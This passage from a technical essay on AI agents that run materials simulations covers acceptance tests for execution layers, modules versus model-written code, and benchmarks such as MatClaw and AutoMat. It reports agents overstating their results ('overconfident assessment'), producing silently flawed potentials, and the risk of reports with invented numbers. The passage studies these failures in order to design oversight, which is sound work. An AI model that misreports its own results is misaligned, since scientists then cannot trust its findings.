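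| Test | Expected outcome | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Request a forbidden setting, such as HSE06 in a module that allows only PBE and PBEsol | An error that names the field and the permitted values, with no job submitted | Only the prompt enforces the limit, or the system silently substitutes another value |
| Request an oversized job, such as 10 nodes for 24 hours | The execution layer refuses it, and so does Slurm if the job reaches it | The allocation depends on the model's restraint |
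| Request a calculation that no module covers | The system states that it has no such module and stops | The model can write its own procedure, or it runs the nearest match |
| Corrupt a handoff by replacing one spinel's charge density with another's | The next job does not start, and the log names the altered file | The system checks that a file exists but not what it contains |
| Submit the same request ten times and compare the plans and input files | Identical materials, modules, settings and input files | The model controls choices that the designers believed were fixed |
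| Trace a sample of reported values to their files | Each value matches a converged run under the approved plan | The report contains invented, outdated or wrongly copied numbers |

The first three tests need two versions, one in which a user makes the request in ordinary English and one in which a tester sends the same tool call straight to the server, without the model. The direct call is needed because the model may decline the user's request, which would hide that nothing else would have stopped it. For the oversized job, the tester should also submit a script directly to Slurm under the agent's account. The tester could also submit many small jobs that together exceed the budget.

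The handoff test should use a valid charge density file from a similar crystal, because a missing file is too easy to detect. The execution layer can catch the swap by comparing the file's checksum with the one it recorded when the static calculation finished. Chen and colleagues likewise planted plausible false results in DREAMS-MOF's data. If the system relies on a language-model judge, the tester should also disconnect the judge and confirm that work stops.

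Repeating a request matters most when the model has a lot of freedom. The DREAMS-DFT developers report that the number of steps, the intermediate decisions and the repairs vary between runs of the same study. Such variation may be acceptable in a single investigation, but not in a ranking of thousands of materials. The model's explanations can differ between repeats as long as the input files do not. If one plan in ten departs from the approved one, ten repeats have a 65% chance of including a departure, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 repeats.

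The tracing test should include random values and the top of the ranking, where an error would do the most harm. As with the pilot batch, finding no errors in a sample of 60 is still consistent with an error rate of about 5%, or 150 of the 3,000 spinels. Software should therefore compare every reported number with its file, so that the person only has to judge whether the number is linked to the right kind of result. For instance, a band gap from the static calculation may match its file exactly but not be the band gap the plan called for.

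The tester should also pick 20 materials from the approved plan, including some known failures, and look for them in the report. This can reveal omissions that no check of the reported values could find. The group should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, a module or the cluster's configuration, since any of these changes can remove a limit that worked before.

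## Choosing between fixed modules and code written by the model

A system that passes this acceptance test refuses any calculation that no module covers. This protects a screening campaign, but it can delay a scientist whose question has changed. For example, the first results might suggest that a spinel's band gap depends on which metal atoms occupy which sites, and the scientist might then want to know how much energy it takes for the two metals to swap sites. If no module computes this, either an expert has to write a new one or the model needs permission to write code.

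### The objection to fixed modules

A model with fixed tools can use only methods that someone designed in advance. Dawson and colleagues object that research doesn't work this way. During a DFT study, an expert may switch pseudopotentials, compare spin states, add a convergence test or introduce a new analysis step in response to the last calculation.

Dawson and colleagues use the atomisation energy as an example. One planned calculation needs only three tools, to build the molecule, run BigDFT and combine the energies. Then the scientist asks for other pseudopotentials, spin-polarised reference atoms and tests of several numerical settings. If there were three families of pseudopotentials, two treatments of the atoms' spin and three convergence tests, a separate tool for every combination would mean 18 tools. One tool with three extra fields could handle them all, but its designers would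 have to work out which combinations are valid. Dawson and colleagues decided against a fully general interface because the model would have to manage an enormous number of options and the constraints between them.

In the LARA-HPC test, the workflow had to change. BigDFT surrounds each atom with a region of coarser resolution to save computing time, and the function set_rmult changes the size of that region. LARA-HPC had to vary this size to converge the atomisation energy, but the code that prepared the inputs had no argument for it, so the model rewrote that code to accept one.

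The printed change is only a few lines long. It adds an optional argument and passes the value to BigDFT. A developer could do this just as easily in a module, and every later user would then have the new field. The example therefore shows that modules need a maintainer and that a scientist may have to wait for one. The objection is stronger for changes that take more work, such as adding a convergence loop or a new set of reference calculations. Dawson and colleagues accept that generated code needs much more careful validation, which is the purpose of their dry run.

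### MatClaw, an agent that works in Python

Zhang and Yakobson (2026), in *MatClaw*, make the fullest case for having the model write code. They point out that most materials agents support one simulation program or a fixed sequence of tasks, while a real study may compute reference energies with VASP, train an interatomic potential with another program, and then use it in molecular dynamics to simulate how atoms move over time. With fixed tools, each new capability needs another hand-written function. Loops, branches and error recovery are also awkward to express as a series of tool calls but easy to write in Python. They cite a comparison of 17 language models in which actions written as code succeeded up to 20% more often than actions in other text formats.

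The code that MatClaw's model writes calls established libraries, such as pymatgen, atomate2 and jobflow, which check inputs, handle crystal symmetry, recover from some errors and submit the jobs. The model never deals with the simulation programs directly. Much of the execution layer is therefore still conventional software, but the model can combine the parts in any order and change any setting that the libraries expose.

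To use a library, the model must know its functions. Zhang and Yakobson tested this knowledge with multiple-choice questions and let the model search the source code or documentation in half of the tests. These are the results for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

| Subject of the questions | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| pymatgen, a popular library | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| VASP's documentation | 85.8% | 99.4% |
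| jobflow-remote, a little-known library | 76.3% | 97.3% |

They treat this accuracy of about 99% as the reliability of a single step, although picking one of four answers is easier than writing the code. Even at 98.7% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is about 52%. But mistakes of this type usually cause an immediate error message, and in the demonstrations the agent typically corrected them within a step or two.

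The more serious mistakes produced no error message. All three demonstrations concern a single layer of CuInP₂S₆, in which each copper atom can sit in an upper or lower position. An electric field can move the atoms between the two, which reverses the material's polarisation.

The first task was to train an interatomic potential that reproduces an existing one. The training data had to include copper atoms moving between the two positions, but the agent's simulations lasted only one picosecond, and no atoms made the move in that time. The potential still met the accuracy target, with an average force error of 0.082 eV/Å against a limit of 0.10, because the test structures came from an equally short simulation. The agent finished in 44 minutes, but its potential was unreliable for the process under study. For the second attempt, the researchers gave the agent a published paper on the method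 and required at least 20 picoseconds per simulation. The data then included many such moves. The error rose to 0.103 eV/Å because the test was harder, and two more rounds of training reduced it to 0.098.

The agent failed in a similar way when it had to find the temperature at which the material loses its polarisation. It reported 230 ± 35 K, although its data showed more order at 350 K than at 300 K, which is physically implausible and suggests that the simulations were too short. After the researchers added one sentence requiring a convergence check, the agent reported 261 ± 10 K and needed 8 steps instead of 17. No reference value was available for a single layer, but when the agent repeated the work for the bulk crystal, it got 343 ± 5 K, close to the published value of about 340 K for the same potential.

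The agent succeeded at the remaining task on its first attempt. It searched for a combination of field and temperature at which the reversal spreads from one copper atom to the next, and found one after 14 simulations. The researchers had supplied the measure of success and the limits of the search. The best result scored 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3.

Zhang and Yakobson conclude that the model writes code reliably but lacks practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. The search supports their case for code, since hardly anyone would have prepared a module for it. But the two failures favor workflow modules, which typically include a minimum simulation length and a convergence check. A module applies both for every later user, not just in runs whose prompt mentions them. The demonstrations also used an existing interatomic potential instead of DFT, so they don't show whether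 the model would choose consistent DFT settings for thousands of materials.

### Skills and written procedures as a middle position

A library can also give a coding agent tested parts and leave it free to combine them. *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a library for general-purpose agents such as Claude Code. Its lowest level contains more than 50 tools, which are Python functions with declared input and output types. The level above contains more than 100 skills, similar to OpenClaw's, each for one kind of question. The skill for making an amorphous material, for instance, enlarges the crystal cell and then runs three molecular dynamics simulations. The agent selects skills, arranges them into a plan, and carries it out after the user approves it. Written rules set standards for the work, such as searching the literature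 first.

Deng and colleagues state that type checks almost eliminate invented inputs in routine tool calls. A type check would still accept the one-picosecond value that spoiled MatClaw's training data, and the skills are only guidance.

The team also measured how much published research the library covers. It used text mining to extract the skills used in 500 random papers from *npj Computational Materials*, then compared those skills with the library. On average, AtomisticSkills covered 56.2% of the skills in a paper. It covered about 15% of the papers completely and about 12% not at all. These figures measure overlap in subject matter, not whether an agent could repeat the work. They do help quantify the rigidity objection, since a model confined to this large library could not have completed roughly 85% of the studies. But journals select for novelty, whereas a campaign of 3,000 relaxations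 repeats the same few procedures.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system from Seoul National University that gives the model more freedom. Paimon's agents search the simulation software's official documentation and then write their own scripts. Procedures written by experts or extracted from papers specify the system size, time step and duration. Several language-model calls vote on each script before it runs. Park and colleagues argue that earlier systems needed fixed tools because older models could not write such scripts reliably, and that the main limit is now how well the documentation covers a task.

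They also give an example of how hard script errors can be to spot. Suppose the user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent writes 1, the simulation only takes longer, and if it writes 10, the simulation crashes at once. But if it writes 3, the simulation finishes with corrupted thermodynamics. A reviewer would have to notice that one digit in the script, whereas an input field with an upper limit of 2 would reject the 3.

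### El Agente Potente, with a fixed graph and a coding mode

*El Agente Potente* (Ko, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for simulations with interatomic potentials that offers both fixed modules and code written by the model. Standard tasks go through a typed execution graph, a fixed network of steps that accept and return only data of declared types. A language model turns the user's request into one structured call. Ordinary code then relaxes the structures, a second language model picks the next calculation for each structure from nine options, and ordinary code runs it. If a structure fails, the system records the failure, so every input has an entry in the output.

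For other tasks, the model writes a Python script, which can call the same tested functions or the whole graph. In one demonstration, the user wanted to compare three interatomic potentials on 1,000 crystals. The model wrote only the loop over crystals and potentials, while existing functions did the relaxations and elastic calculations. All 3,000 combinations finished.

Ko and colleagues tested repeatability on 500 structures from the Materials Project. The two tasks were computing elastic moduli, which measure resistance to compression and shear, and computing heat capacity at 300 K. For each task, the team ran the graph and a hand-written Python script five times each, with the same potential and settings. Results varied little between runs with either method, and the two methods' averages agreed closely. Only one compound, YbZn₂P₂, sometimes failed, and it did so with both methods because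 one step in processing its crystal cell is sensitive to tiny numerical differences.

Close agreement is expected because ordinary code did the numerical work in both cases. The test adds evidence that the language models made consistent choices. With 500 structures and five runs, the model inside the graph had to choose a calculation about 2,500 times per task, and a wrong choice would have left a result missing. But when a user wants the same property for every structure, code could make that choice too. The test covered only the graph, so it doesn't show whether the coding mode would produce equivalent scripts five times in a row.

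A second test compared the graph with Claude Code, which used AtomisticSkills. Both systems computed how much carbon dioxide the metal-organic framework HKUST-1 takes up at 298 K and 1 bar, five times each.

| | El Agente Potente | Claude Code with AtomisticSkills |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake (mmol/g) | 1.88 ± 0.12 | 1.25 ± 0.57 |
| Heat of adsorption (kJ/mol) | 22.79 ± 0.53 | 13.81 ± 0.77 |
| Language-model cost per run | $0.152 | $0.638 |
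| Tool calls per run | 1 | 17 to 30 |

The spread in uptake is about 6% of the average for El Agente Potente and 46% for Claude Code, whose results ranged from 0.54 to 2.16 mmol/g. Claude Code had to rebuild the procedure in every run. It relaxed the framework first in one run, considered doing so but decided against it in another, and didn't consider it in the other three. That choice can't explain the whole spread, because the lowest uptake came from a run without relaxation. The simulations were short, so chance probably also contributed.

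The test measures repeatability, not accuracy. Experiments give an uptake of about 4.1 to 4.2 mmol/g, more than twice the higher of the two averages. The systems also used different interatomic potentials, sampling protocols and language models, so El Agente Potente's higher value is not evidence for its design. The cost per run excludes the work of building the graph, and part of the difference in cost may come from model prices.

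A repeatable procedure can also be consistently wrong. In another demonstration, El Agente Potente used two interatomic potentials to compute the energy of a reaction on an iron surface. A published DFT calculation gave +0.85 eV. The first potential gave +0.53 eV, but the second gave −2.28 eV, so a module built on the second would get the sign of this reaction energy wrong on every run.

### Reproducing published findings

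The 53% success rate mentioned earlier comes from AutoMat, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues that tests agents that write their own code. It contains 85 numerical claims from ten papers in computational materials science. The agent receives a claim, the paper and, for some claims, code or data. It must work out the procedure, run it on a cluster and decide whether the results support the claim. Another language-model agent, which can see an expert's solution, scores the attempt from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as a success. In 80% of the 40 attempts checked, its score was within one point of an expert's.

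Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 3.52. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 2.44, and succeeded on 23% of the claims. Agents succeeded on 37 to 71% of the claims when they were given the original custom code, trained models or datasets, but when they had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper using public tools, every system except Claude Code with Opus had a success rate close to zero. The two groups of claims may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that working code from an expert greatly helps an agent.

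Huang and colleagues also built an agent that separates planning from execution. It first plans without being able to change any files, and then prepares the software. A fixed program runs the planned steps and calls the model only to diagnose failures. Finally, the agent extracts and assesses the results. The team compared it with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. The two scored the same on 44.7% of the claims, and each did better on roughly half of the rest. Their agent seemed somewhat more rigorous, but the difference was not statistically significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.076). The table shows how many of the 85 attempts had each type of failure.

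| Type of failure | Claude Code | Structured agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete procedure | 44 | 50 |
| Departure from the paper's method | 26 | 25 |
| Failure during execution | 25 | 34 |
| Overconfident assessment | 17 | 9 |

The structured agent overstated its results less often but had more trouble completing the work. Huang and colleagues think this is because Claude Code can repair and adapt its procedure as it goes. Experts and the scoring agent agreed only moderately on these labels, so small differences in the table mean little.

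This result suggests that separating the two layers is not enough by itself. The structured agent had no workflow modules and no added scientific knowledge, so the model still had to invent each procedure. In LatticeMind's ablation, by contrast, validators with rules for a particular DFT code made a large difference. The benefit seems to come mainly from tested content in the execution layer.

The models in AutoMat date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. *MatOS* (2026), published in October, includes a more recent comparison. It describes an agent system from Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing that organises tools, skills and workflows as reusable parts. With the same underlying model, the system's success rate exceeded that of Codex, a general coding agent, by 2.13% on MatTools, a test of skill with materials software, and by 4.17% on SciAgentGym. These are the developers' own results,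 and the advantage is modest. Neither benchmark measures whether thousands of results are comparable, which matters most in a campaign.

### A decision rule

The choice depends on how often a procedure repeats, how much an error costs and whether a validator can catch it. A rough calculation combines the three. Let B be the time it takes to build and test a module, and p the chance that a newly written script contains a silent error. Let d be the share of those errors that the checks catch, and L the time lost when one escapes. If the module itself rarely fails, it saves time once the number of occasions on which the model would otherwise write the procedure afresh exceeds

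n = B / [p × (1 − d) × L].

Suppose a module takes 40 hours to build, a new script has a 10% chance of a silent error, and an error that no one catches wastes 100 hours.

| Situation | Uses needed to justify a module |
|---|---|
| No validator | 4 |
| A validator that catches 80% of the errors | 20 |
| The same validator, and an error wastes only 10 hours | 200 |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for this kind of work. Two of MatClaw's three first attempts ended in a silent error, so 10% may be too low for open-ended tasks.

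The formula counts how often the model writes the procedure, not how many materials it covers. If one script relaxes all 3,000 spinels, the model has written it only once, but an error could spoil the whole campaign. L is then so large that a module is worth building even for a single use. The following rule is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Procedure | Checks exist | No checks exist |
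|---|---|---|
| Repeats often, or runs on a whole campaign | Build a module | Build a module, and write the checks with it |
| Rare, and an error costs little | Let the model write code in a sandbox with a small budget | Do the same, but treat the result as a lead to confirm |
| Rare, and an error costs a lot | Let the model write code, then have an expert review it and run a pilot | Have an expert write the procedure, with the model as an assistant |

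### Turning tested code into a module

The question about metals trading places begins in the middle row of this table. In a normal spinel such as MgAl₂O₄, the magnesium atoms have four oxygen neighbours each and the aluminium atoms have six. In a fully inverse spinel, half of the aluminium has traded places with all of the magnesium. The scientist wants

ΔE = E(inverse) − E(normal),

per formula unit. The model writes a script that makes the exchange, calls the existing relaxation module for both crystals and subtracts the energies. The module supplies the DFT settings, so they match for both crystals.

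The script can still contain a poor choice of its own, such as a cell that is too small. The smallest cell has 14 atoms, including four sites with six neighbours each. Magnesium takes two of these sites, and the six ways of placing it are all equivalent by symmetry, so the script would test only one arrangement. A 56-atom cell has 16 such sites, which eight magnesium atoms can occupy in 12,870 ways, although many of these are also equivalent. With the smallest cell, the script would finish normally and return a plausible energy, even if another arrangement had a much lower one. Using too small a cell is the same kind of mistake as MatClaw's one-picosecond simulations.

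An expert who reads the script can catch the problem and decide how many arrangements to sample in the larger cell. The expert then tests the script on cases with known answers. The energy should be positive for MgAl₂O₄, which prefers the normal arrangement, and negative for NiFe₂O₄, which prefers the inverse one. Similarly, Deng and colleagues write a manual and examples for each of their skills, compare its results with published values where these exist, and run automatic tests on the underlying tools.

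After these tests, the group can fix the procedure as a module. The model may set only the material's identifier. The module's code derives the arrangements from the crystal structure, and the cell size and number of samples are fixed. The group can also add a simple validator rule that the number of atoms of each element must stay the same, since the atoms only trade places. The contract requires every relaxation to finish under the same version of the plan before the module subtracts any energies.

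The group then gives the module a version number, adds it to the planner's list and stops using the original script in campaigns. MatOS similarly registers each reusable part with an identifier, its dependencies and its origin, and proposes revisions based on execution records and user feedback. It adopts a revision only after checking its structure and reviewing its meaning. If a revision changes the physics, an expert should do that review. Each new version must pass the earlier tests again and then a pilot batch before the scientist runs it on all 3,000 spinels.
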